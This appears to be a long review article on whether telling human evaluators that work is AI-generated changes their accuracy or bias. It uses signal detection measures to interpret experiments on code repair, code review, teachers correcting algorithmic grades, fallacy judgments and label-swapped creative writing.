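# Does Knowing That the Subject Is an AI Make Human Evaluators Sharper or More Biased?

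## What evaluators can be told, and how to tell sharper from more biased

Programmers review code that language models wrote, teachers mark essays that may have come from a chatbot, and safety testers question new models before release. Some of these evaluators know they are dealing with an AI, some suspect it, and some have no idea. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on what difference this knowledge makes, and the results can help whoever sets up an evaluation decide what to tell the evaluators.

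An editor asks two equally skilled reviewers to check the same one-page answer about drug doses, but labels one copy "written by an AI". The reviewer with the unlabeled copy marks three statements as wrong, and the reviewer with the labeled copy marks five. The label may have prompted the second reviewer to look up doses that the first took on trust, in which case the additional marks identify real errors. Or it may only have made correct statements look doubtful. The editor can't tell which from the number of marks. To find out, the editor needs an independent answer key and has to check how each reviewer judged the correct statements as well as the wrong ones.

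*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) used a similar set-up to study how people edit scientific abstracts. Participants edited either an original abstract or an AI-generated one, and some of them knew which they had. There were reasons to expect this knowledge to affect editing in both directions. People often report that they read AI text more critically and watch for invented facts, while knowing that a human wrote something can make them trust it more or hesitate to change it.

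### States of knowledge

A *blind* evaluator judges a system or its output without being told whether AI is involved. An *alerted* evaluator knows that AI may be present, but not which items or conversation partners are AI. An *informed* evaluator is told that the subject is an AI or that an AI made it, which may be true or false. Experimenters give false information so that they can put an AI label on a person's work and measure the effect of the label alone. Many studies also include a comparison group that is told a human did the work.

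Researchers at the University of Michigan compared several of these states. They showed more than 1,300 people AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. They told one group nothing about the source, another that an AI had written the messages, another (falsely) that a human had, and the last that it could be either. The researchers found that most people do not consider that a personal message might come from an AI. So a blind evaluator usually assumes the author is human.

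True and false labels can affect evaluators differently, because a false label may clash with the item itself. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-generated faces labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human", or unlabelled. Wrongly labelled faces produced a larger P3 than unlabelled faces did. Psychologists link this brain signal to re-evaluating what one sees. An experiment that uses false labels may therefore measure some reaction to the mismatch as well as the reaction to the label.

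Knowing that an AI wrote a text is also different from knowing how often the AI makes mistakes. Telling evaluators that a model gets one dose in ten wrong gives them some information about its competence, while telling them that it tends to confuse milligrams with micrograms gives them a specific error to look for. That second hint would be just as useful if a tired pharmacist had written the text.

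Experiments often combine a source label with a claim of competence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) attributed its messages to an *expert* AI model. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, credited a short story to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing". Each label includes a claim of competence, so its effect may differ from that of the word "AI" alone. There is also a risk of crediting a source label with the effect of a fuller briefing. In two online experiments on people checking information that an AI had extracted, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that both the information given before the task and the way the screen presented information during it changed how well participants caught errors. This is a good reason to take briefings seriously, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the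 word "AI" alone.

### Faults, ratings and sources

The evaluator's task matters as much as what the evaluator knows. *Finding faults* means identifying defects that someone else can verify, such as a wrong dose or a bug. *Rating quality* means scoring qualities such as clarity, creativity or trustworthiness, usually with no correct answer to check the score against. *Identifying the source* means judging whether a human or an AI did the work. That judgment can be correct or incorrect, but knowing the source doesn't show whether the work is good.

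Success at one of these tasks doesn't reliably predict success at the others. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people on average cannot reliably distinguish AI-generated from human-generated content better than chance. Yet in several of the reviewed studies, evaluators who could not identify the author still compared the documents' quality and rated the AI ones as better.

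Ratings and guesses about the source also influence each other, which makes some evidence hard to interpret. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to attribute artworks they like to humans, whatever the real source. If gallery visitors give low marks to pictures they think are AI work, the belief may have lowered the marks, or the visitors may have disliked the pictures first and guessed AI as a result. Assigning the labels at random avoids this problem because visitors' taste then can't affect which pictures are labeled as AI work.

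It is easy to confuse finding faults with identifying a source when the label is a kind of warning. An AI label on a news picture indicates how the picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested such labels on 1,354 people, using true and false claims illustrated by either AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, which alone would have looked like a success. But participants also became more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images and more inclined to believe false claims with human-made ones. They were judging the truth of the claim by the origin of the picture. Their doubt about the true claims is an example of *overcorrection*, which means rejecting or marking down sound work because one believes it comes from an AI.

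### No label is a different comparison from a human label

Many experiments compare an AI label with a human label. The difference may not be the effect of disclosing AI, though readers treat it that way, because the human label can also change scores. Suppose a story scores 5.0 with a human byline and 4.5 with either an AI byline or no byline. The human byline raised the score by half a point, and disclosing the AI didn't lower it. For someone deciding whether to tell evaluators about an AI, the comparison with no label matters most, because the realistic alternative is to say nothing.

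Todasco and Cesare gave each of 254 readers one of two AI-written stories of about 200 words, under a human name, under Claude's name or with no author line. They predicted that ratings for the unlabelled stories would fall halfway between the other two, but those ratings were the lowest. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI name and 4.37 with no name. The differences were not statistically significant, so the order may be noise. The same readers' guesses about effort are more informative. They put the writing time at about 148 minutes with the human name, 75 with no name and 6 with the AI name, which suggests that readers who saw no name mostly pictured a person writing. Todasco and Cesare point out that removing the author line removes the presence of any author as well as the information about which kind, so their blind condition differed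 from the others in two ways.

Researchers can also choose whether to change the label or the work. A *label experiment* keeps the work the same and changes only its stated source. This isolates the effect of being told the source, but it doesn't show whether people respond differently to real AI work and real human work. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) argues that testing this requires genuine AI content without a label. Mitrevska and colleagues varied both by pairing each actual source with each label. They reported that the brain responses they measured were equivalent for real and generated faces but varied with the label.

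### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

When there is an answer key, signal detection theory can distinguish an evaluator who is better at detecting faults from one who just flags more items. It assumes that each item looks wrong to the evaluator to some degree. Faulty items look more wrong on average, but some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. The evaluator sets a threshold, called the criterion, and flags every item that looks more wrong than that.

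Two figures then describe the evaluator's performance. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty items that the evaluator flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the evaluator flags. The hit rate alone doesn't separate the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones from the willingness to flag. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives several examples from outside AI. Hypnosis sometimes improves recall but also increases false memories, so hypnotised people may simply be readier to report things they are unsure of. Factory inspectors often catch fewer defects as a shift wears on, usually because they have become less willing to flag, so managers who tried to restore the inspectors' sensitivity would usually be addressing the wrong problem.

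Studies still commonly report only hits. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The results show which errors the tools missed (the seven that none of them caught were all omissions). But Litvak did not measure false positives, as the paper acknowledges, so the results cannot establish which tool best distinguishes errors from correct text. A tool that objected to every sentence would also score very well.

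The two standard measures combine both rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of a normal distribution lies. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The same percentage-point difference changes z more near the extremes, so a rise from 95% to 99% increases z by about 0.68, while a rise from 50% to 54% increases it by only 0.10. *Sensitivity*, d', is the distance between the average faulty item and the average sound item as the evaluator perceives them, and a value of 0 means the evaluator cannot tell them apart. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the evaluator's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is positive for evaluators who want strong evidence before flagging an item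 and negative for those who flag readily.

In this invented example, three groups of evaluators each check 100 answers, 50 faulty and 50 sound. One group is blind, while groups A and B know that an AI wrote the answers. The counts are averages per evaluator.

| Group | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | d' | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1.10 | 0.29 | 70% |
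| Informed A | 37.5 of 50 (75%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 1.52 | 0.08 | 77.5% |
| Informed B | 37.5 of 50 (75%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 1.09 | −0.13 | 70.5% |

For the blind group, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84. Their difference gives a d' of about 1.10, and minus half their sum gives a c of about 0.29. Both informed groups find a quarter more faults than the blind group, but only group A has become sharper. Group B separates good answers from bad no better than the blind evaluators do, and its additional catches came with seven more false alarms. A report that gave only the number of faults found would make the two groups look equally improved.

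Including sound items can overturn a conclusion that looked secure. For decades psychologists have shown that people absorbed in a task miss obvious things, such as a person in a gorilla suit, and have relied on asking them afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, added trials on which nothing unusual had appeared. In one experiment, 71% of people said yes when there was something to notice and about 7% did when there was not. This gives a c of 0.45, which means people were reluctant to say yes, so some of the supposed blindness was caution.

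*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) provides an example of a real gain in sensitivity. Analysts sorted real images from AI-generated ones before and after a training session, and their d' rose by 0.36. The session had shown them 50 AI images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught them just to answer "AI" more often, but the criterion moved in that direction by a small and statistically insignificant 0.12. The analysts had become better at identifying the source, though this doesn't mean they would also have become better at finding faults.

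The measures rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d' is independent of the criterion only if the impressions left by faulty and sound items both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Otherwise, a change in willingness to flag can look like a change in sensitivity. Graded verdicts ("certainly faulty", "probably faulty" and so on) are worth collecting because they allow a test of this assumption, which yes/no verdicts do not. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes another problem, in tasks where people watch for rare events. If evaluators almost never flag sound items to begin with, false alarms can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion looks like a loss of sensitivity. And when a judge has to choose which of two conversation partners is the AI, as in some Turing tests, the false-alarm rate does not have its usual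 meaning, because the judge cannot label both as AI.

Telling sharper evaluators from more biased ones also requires an answer key that shows which outputs are actually flawed. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory as a framework for studying people who check AI output, and includes unfair decisions among the errors to catch. An answer key for inaccurate outputs is fairly straightforward to make. But researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can label outputs unfair, and a different standard would turn some hits into false alarms. Ratings of style or creativity have no answer key, so a drop in a poem's score when it is labelled as AI-written cannot by itself show whether readers became more perceptive or more prejudiced.

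### When a lower criterion is right

It is tempting to treat group B's behaviour as a mistake. That depends on how common faults are and what each kind of error costs. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the rule for the criterion that brings the best expected result:

c* = [ln(P(sound) / P(faulty)) + ln Q] / d'

P(sound) and P(faulty) are the proportions of sound and faulty items. Q is the benefit of passing a sound item rather than flagging it, divided by the benefit of catching a faulty item rather than missing it. When the two benefits are equal, Q is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

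If an evaluator with a d' of 1.1 checks human answers, one in five of them faulty, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is ln(4)/1.1, or about 1.26. This is strict because most weak suspicions are wrong when faults are rare, so the evaluator should catch only 24% of the faults and flag about 4% of the sound answers. When the same evaluator checks AI answers, two in five of them faulty, the best criterion drops to ln(1.5)/1.1, or 0.37, with 57% hits and 18% false alarms. If missing a fault is also three times as bad as a false alarm, Q is one third, the best criterion is −0.63, and the evaluator should flag 88% of the faulty answers and 53% of the sound ones. The evaluator's sensitivity is the same in all three cases, so someone who saw only the rise in wrongly flagged AI answers would mistake a change in criterion for prejudice.

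Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. In the invented example, with half the items faulty and equal stakes, the best c is 0, and group B at −0.13 is closer to it than the blind group at 0.29. This is why group B has a slightly higher share of correct verdicts than the blind group, despite its many false alarms.

The rule uses the real fault rate, but evaluators act on the rate they believe. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) describes the well-known finding that people making choices under risk give too much weight to very small stated probabilities. If the same holds for fault rates, an evaluator who is told that an AI gets one answer in a hundred wrong will flag too many answers, even though the information is accurate.

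A label experiment can show that people treat AI work differently, but it can't settle whether they are wrong to do so in their ordinary work. The work in the experiment is identical under both labels, so the fault rate is identical too, and any shift in criterion between the labels looks unjustified. Outside the laboratory, however, evaluators may have learned from experience that AI answers of this kind fail more often. The experiment would then count as bias a habit that is useful in their ordinary work.

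### What the knowledge might do

One prediction is that evaluators who know the subject is an AI will direct their effort to where faults are likely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 developers searched and verified more, and repaired code better, when they knew it was machine-generated. The label gave them a reason to check the code, though it did not show that the code was defective. If this is the usual pattern, d' should rise, as in group A, and it should rise most where evaluators can *probe*, that is, choose questions or run tests that might expose a fault.

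The opposite prediction is that evaluators will defer to the system. An evaluator who thinks the system is competent may check too little because a machine produced the output, which researchers call automation bias. Hits and false alarms then both fall, and c rises. If the evaluator stops reading closely, d' falls as well.

Others expect evaluators to become more suspicious of everything, flagging more across the board, with a lower c and no change in d', as in group B. Knowing may also change very little. The messages in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* were about equally persuasive whether people saw the AI label, the name of a human policy expert or no label. But an unchanged average can hide differences between people. Among Todasco and Cesare's readers, those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story with the AI label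 than with the human one, while the difference disappeared among those with a high opinion.

*Confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek or weigh evidence so that it supports what one already believes, can strengthen either suspicion or deference. It is hard to spot when evaluators choose where to look. A reviewer who distrusts AI might spend twenty minutes on an AI's answer and five on a colleague's. The reviewer will probably find more errors in the AI's answer, and all of them may be real. But the error counts can't be used to compare the two authors, because the reviewer checked the colleague's answer less closely.

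## Experiments that count the errors evaluators catch

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal checking by planting errors in the work. If every evaluator receives the same faulty work and only the stated source differs, a gap in the number of errors caught must come from what the researchers said about the source. The experiments below differ in whether they include evaluators who are told nothing about the source, and whether they include sound work, on which evaluators can raise false alarms. Both differences affect how to interpret the results.

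### Repairing buggy code

The laboratory study of 28 developers mentioned earlier comes closest to the practical choice of whether to tell evaluators about an AI. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave their participants, mostly students, three small Java projects: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a program for managing a zoo. Parts of each had been written by GitHub Copilot, which uses a language model to write code inside the programmer's editor. The researchers chose prompts to elicit mistakes from Copilot, which gave them 12 known bugs. Copilot had hard-coded the sample answer to the puzzle instead of computing it, for example, and had given the lion feathers in the zoo program.

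All 28 participants had to check and repair the same code, and they had 20 minutes for each project. They could run the code, step through it with a debugger and ask Copilot for help, but they could not search the web. The researchers told 14 participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing about where it came from.

The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the blind group 44.6% (p = 0.042), or about seven of 12 bugs per participant compared with a little over five. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one, so the difference is not due to just one or two bugs. Of the 14 blind participants, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised a language model wrote the code. The three who did realise would, if anything, have made the two groups' results more alike.

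The informed participants also used the editor's search and tracing functions more often, 4.6 times per task against 2.8 in the blind group. Eye tracking recorded about 254 seconds of steady gaze per task for the informed group and 207 for the blind group, and the informed participants reported putting in more effort. These results are consistent with the label prompting people to check harder.

But they also used Copilot more, 11.2 times per task against 6.1. They had been told that Copilot wrote the code, and hearing its name may have reminded them to use it, since it was also in their editor. A programmer can fix a bug by asking Copilot for a new version of a routine without ever locating the fault. Tang and colleagues scored repairs, so their result combines finding a fault with fixing it, and some of the gain may come from the fixing.

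Tang and colleagues prefer another explanation, that informed participants compared the code more closely with the prompts that had produced it, left in the files as comments. The evidence for this is weak. The informed group did spend less time on the separate instruction sheet, which largely repeated the prompts. But the gaze figure cited in support is the ratio of time on code to time on comments, which was higher in the informed group (0.233 against 0.179). As printed, this means the informed group paid relatively more attention to the code and less to the prompts.

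The interviews suggest a third possibility, that a label may direct evaluators' attention to particular kinds of error. One participant expected a language model to make mistakes in a program's logic and people to make mistakes in its details, and so would double-check the model's logic and trust its long runs of similar code. A label can only have this effect if the evaluator already knows how the tool tends to fail, and 20 of the 28 participants had never used Copilot before.

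The sample is small, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A p-value of 0.042 on a difference of 13 percentage points implies a 95% confidence interval from about half a point to about 26 points. The true gain could be negligible or twice what the study found, and effects that only just reach significance in small studies tend to be overestimates. The evidence for differences in searching and Copilot use is weaker still, with p-values of 0.078 and 0.093 in a study that compared the groups on many behaviours, so these results are only leads for further research. The participants were also far from professional reviewers, since 12 of them had only just finished an introductory Java course.

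The design also could not measure false alarms on bug-free routines, because every routine that participants checked contained at least one bug. Some participants threw out whole blocks of Copilot's code and wrote their own, and the scoring did not penalise them for losing lines that worked. Repair takes more than suspicion, because the participant has to end up with working code. Still, the informed group could have been as indiscriminate as group B in the invented example, and the repair rate would not have shown it.

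### Accepting or rejecting a code change

A later and much larger experiment did include correct code. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others, the surrounding code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. This design captures both misses, where a participant accepts an incorrect revision, and false alarms, where a participant rejects a correct one.

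The label had no statistically supported effect on either. Reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was harder to follow, and Singh and colleagues found no good evidence that this depended on the label.

This result is not a failed replication of Tang and colleagues, because the studies differed in design. Reviewers here accepted or rejected a revision with one click, whereas Tang's programmers spent 20 minutes getting code to work, and the AI label here was compared with a human label rather than with no label. A null result from 385 people also does not rule out an effect of moderate size. If half of them judged an incorrect revision, about 96 of those people saw each label, and a sample that size would often miss a difference smaller than about 20 percentage points, such as the 13-point difference Tang and colleagues found.

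Developers say they treat AI code differently. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, with matched questions about changes written by people and changes written by AI. About 61% said they demand more evidence before approving an AI's change. If doubts remained, 19.4% would block approval of a human change and 43.9% would block approval of an AI one. In signal detection terms, these developers describe a lower criterion for AI work, which should have produced fewer misses and more false alarms under the AI label in the experiment. The experiment may have been too small to detect this, or people may overestimate how differently they behave. The survey also asked about real AI changes, which come with unclear ownership and missing context, while the experiment changed only a label.

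Rahman and colleagues call the experimental evidence on such labels mixed. One study they include, an older eye-tracking and brain-imaging study of 37 students, found that participants accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. A lower acceptance rate could mean fewer misses, more false alarms or both. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues gave 447 Microsoft engineers four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. They measured ratings and the number of comments, but a reviewer can leave several comments without mentioning the bug. The number of comments did not depend on whether the author had disclosed using AI.

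### Overriding a wrong mark

Evaluators often have to check a judgment instead of a product, as when a teacher reviews a mark proposed by software. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers with an average of about 20 years of experience. Each teacher saw one student's answers to a five-question exercise, a list showing which answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was either too harsh, because four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, or too lenient, because only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

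The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. When the proposed mark was three points too harsh, the remaining error averaged 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label. The teachers therefore removed slightly more than half of the error they attributed to a colleague and slightly less than half of the one they attributed to an AI. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or changed it to 8, these averages would mean that 46% kept a colleague's unfair mark and 53% kept the AI's.

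The study's headline figure is a 22% larger error under the AI label. This comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, which estimates the difference at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The AI label was associated with poorer correction in both estimates, but readers who see only the percentage may imagine a difference larger than 0.20 to 0.30 points.

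For lenient marks, the remaining error did not differ detectably between the human label (1.93 points) and the AI label (1.81 points). The interval around the adjusted estimate runs from −0.63 to 0.41, and an effect as large as the one for harsh marks falls well within it. Goulas and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction between the label and the direction of the error, but the lenient estimate is so imprecise that the contrast between harsh and lenient marks still needs to be replicated.

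The list beside the exercise contained the answer, so the error was easy to see, and the experiment mostly measures whether teachers were willing to overrule a visibly wrong mark. That willingness matters for oversight, since spotting an error does little good if the evaluator lets it stand, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether teachers would notice a subtler mistake. No teacher saw a correct mark either, so the study cannot show whether those who overruled a colleague more readily would also have changed correct marks.

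The most serious limitation is that every teacher saw a source label. If teachers without a label would have left an error of 1.39 points on harsh marks, the AI label made teachers worse at correcting them. If they would have left 1.59 points, the AI label had no effect, and believing that a colleague had marked harshly led the other teachers to correct more of the error. A school therefore can't use this experiment to decide whether to reveal that its marks come from software.

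Goulas and colleagues also tried to find out why the label mattered. After marking, teachers rated the source's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. An estimated 73% of the effect on harsh marks passed through perceived ability and 47% through perceived responsibility. These shares can add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap heavily. If this is right, teachers let the harsh marks stand because they thought the AI was competent.

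The teachers' ratings fit poorly with that explanation. Teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the human colleague's in both scenarios, although the gap was smaller for harsh marks. An indirect effect is the label's effect on perceived ability multiplied by the relationship between perceived ability and the remaining error. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, the product can be positive only if teachers who rated the source as more able left smaller errors, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive.

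General trust in AI does not explain the result either. On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers averaged 0.03 for belief that AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 for the ethical acceptability of doing so. Teachers who were, on average, unwilling to let an AI grade still corrected less of its error than of a colleague's. Evaluators' stated trust in a system is evidently a poor predictor of whether they will correct it.

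### Judging flawed arguments

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, included an unlabelled group and sound items, both of which the grading study lacked. They asked 505 people in the United States to judge the reasoning in 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy. One fallacious comment argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. After a brief explanation of what to look for, participants rated each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5.

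The researchers assigned each participant to one of five groups. Four groups each read a different description of who had written all the comments: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. The fifth group read nothing about the source.

| Stated source | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
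| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The last column is similar to sensitivity, since it measures how far apart participants rated good and bad reasoning. It is not a d', because participants gave ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts and the averages do not show how much individual ratings varied.

The human label made people worse at judging fallacious comments, while the AI label brought no detectable improvement over no label. Readers rated sound comments 1.47 points above fallacious ones when the comments were unlabelled and 1.28 points above when they were labelled as AI-written. The gap under the human label was only a third of the gap under the AI label, so comparing those two groups alone would wrongly suggest that knowing about an AI makes people much sharper. Ratings of fallacious comments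 did not differ reliably between the AI and unlabelled groups (p = 0.52), and ratings of sound comments were about the same in all five groups.

Humans had written all of the comments with AI assistance, so "human with AI assistance" was the accurate label. The group that saw it did almost as badly as the group told that a human was the author. When the researchers asked participants what the mixed labels meant, they took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished. In this experiment, honest disclosure of AI involvement went with much poorer detection of bad reasoning than no disclosure.

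Participants who saw either of the human-led labels also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which fits the idea that they relaxed. Oddly, the unlabelled group did not relax. The University of Michigan researchers found that people who are told nothing about the source of a personal message usually assume a human wrote it. If readers of unsigned news comments assumed the same, they should have behaved like the human-label group. Maybe people no longer assume that a stranger's comment online was written by a person. Or maybe a statement from the researchers that a human wrote everything works as an endorsement, while a silent assumption does not. Nahar and colleagues did not ask unlabelled participants to guess the source before judging the comments, so both explanations remain open.

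A human label raised the rating of a bad argument by almost a full point on a five-point scale. That is a very large effect, and it should be replicated before anyone builds on it. Expert annotators often disagree about which fallacies these comments contain, so the answer key is less certain than a list of software bugs. Half of the comments were fallacious and the researchers had told everyone to look for faulty reasoning, so participants were probably more vigilant than people scrolling through comments at home. However, the result held among the 415 participants who could correctly identify their source condition afterwards.

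### Editing without an answer key

The abstract-editing study *Accepted with Minor Revisions* compares participants who were told an abstract's source with participants who were told nothing, but it has no planted errors. Its 297 participants, who had a background in computer science, each edited three abstracts of published papers, either the originals or versions that the language model GPT-4o had written. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted their work. The reviewers, who did not know the source, compared each edited abstract with the published original. An abstract passed if at least two of its three reviewers scored it above the midpoint of the scale.

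Participants who knew that an AI had written their abstract did not edit it more than those who knew nothing about its source. They changed 211 characters on average, compared with 245 (p = 0.18). Disclosure had a clearer effect on human-written abstracts. Participants changed fewer characters when they knew that a person had written the abstract (248) than when they knew nothing about its source (310, p = 0.045), perhaps because they hesitated to rewrite someone else's prose.

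Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the AI abstracts whose editors knew the source and 70.6% of those whose editors did not (p = 0.08). For human abstracts, the corresponding rates were 73.6% and 73.0%. The AI figures are only weak evidence that knowing the source sharpened editors, leading them to make fewer but better changes. The study's analysis links the higher acceptance to the amount of editing, but that can't explain it, because abstracts with more editing were accepted more often and informed editors edited less.

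The number of characters changed does not measure the number of errors caught, because an edit may correct a false statement or replace a good phrase with a worse one. The reviewers' decisions do not measure it either. They judged whether an abstract did justice to the research compared with the original, which is closer to rating quality than to counting errors.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Comparison | Hits measured | False alarms measured | Direction of effect |
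|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | AI label with no label | Yes, as bugs repaired | No | More repairs with the AI label |
| Singh and colleagues | AI label with human label | Yes | Yes | No supported difference |
| Goulas and colleagues, harsh marks | AI label with human label | Yes, as error left in the mark | No | Poorer correction with the AI label |
| Goulas and colleagues, lenient marks | AI label with human label | Yes, as error left in the mark | No | No detectable difference |
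| Nahar and colleagues | AI label with no label | Indirectly, by ratings | Indirectly, by ratings | No detectable difference |
| Nahar and colleagues | Human label with no label | Indirectly, by ratings | Indirectly, by ratings | Poorer detection with the human label |
| *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, AI abstracts | AI label with no label | No | No | Fewer edits and more acceptances, neither significant |

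The studies disagree partly because they use different comparison groups. Three compare an AI label with no label, and one of those doesn't count errors. Of the other two, Tang and colleagues found an improvement in a very small sample, and Nahar and colleagues found none in a larger one. The grading and code-review experiments compare an AI label with a human label. The fallacy study shows how such a comparison can mislead, because without its unlabelled group it would have been the strongest evidence in the table that knowing the subject is an AI makes people sharper.

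The tasks also differed in what evaluators could do with a suspicion. A programmer who suspects Copilot's code can run it, trace a variable, look at the output and try again, and each of these steps may expose a real bug. The teachers had nothing further to look up because they already had a list of the correct answers, so the label could only change how willing they were to overrule the mark. Participants in the fallacy study were somewhere in between, since they could reread a comment more slowly but could not test it. This fits the prediction that a label helps most where evaluators can probe. But none of these experiments varied the opportunity to probe, so it remains a guess based on comparing studies that differ in many other ways.

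The grading study did vary the direction of the error. Correcting a harsh mark requires being more generous than the source, while correcting a lenient one requires being stricter. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people can mistake harshness for competence, so a strict algorithm seems rigorous while a strict colleague seems only unkind. Bugs have no such direction, so results from code review may not apply well when an AI proposes a score, a diagnosis or a risk rating, which can be wrong in two opposite ways.

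Expertise might also explain the difference, but no study gave people with different levels of expertise the same task under the same labels. The group that improved was mostly students, while the group that deferred was experienced teachers. In the grading study, the extra error under the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, although the intervals for some of these subgroups overlap. In the abstract-editing study, participants who were willing to use AI for writing edited AI abstracts less once they knew the source, while the others hardly changed. In both studies, being comfortable with AI may do more than skill in the subject to make people leave its work alone.

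Evaluators' familiarity with AI may also matter. Most of the participants in Tang and colleagues' study had never used Copilot, so they learned something new from the label. When Butler and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2025, 97.8% of the engineers used AI to write code. A label that could apply to nearly any piece of code in the company gives a reviewer little reason to check one piece more carefully than another.

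## Experiments that record ratings of the same work under different labels

In most label experiments, researchers ask for a score or a preference rather than count errors. If an AI label lowers an essay's average rating from 4.0 stars to 3.6, readers may have spotted a weak argument, or they may just think less of AI writing. Researchers cannot tell which from the average alone.

Lin and Zhang varied both the label and the truth of the science texts that 433 people judged. Disclosing AI involvement made correct texts seem less credible and false ones more credible, so readers became worse at telling them apart. If Lin and Zhang had used only correct texts, they would have seen readers become more sceptical and might have mistaken that for better judgment.

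### No labels, true labels and swapped labels

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used a three-condition design that has become common for measuring label effects. They took 30 passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one dull episode on a bus in 99 styles. For each passage, they had GPT-4 write another version from a plain account of the episode and a short instruction. Then 556 people each compared five pairs and picked the passage that better matched the named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

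One group saw the passages marked only "A" and "B", in a task that didn't mention AI, and chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. A second group saw the true labels and chose it 47.8% of the time. The third group saw swapped labels, with GPT-4's passage under Queneau's name and Queneau's under GPT-4's, and chose the AI passage 61.5% of the time.

Every group saw the same passages, so the 13.7-point gap between the two labelled groups measures the effect of swapping the labels. If labels only ever moved people towards the passage with the human label, about one choice in seven depended on which passage had that label.

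Blind readers slightly preferred the AI passages. Compared with that baseline, accurate labels moved choices 7.5 points, and swapped labels moved them 6.2 points the other way, so true information shifted choices about as much as false information did. Without the blind group, the 47.8% result under true labels would look like even-handed judging, since it does not differ significantly from 50%.

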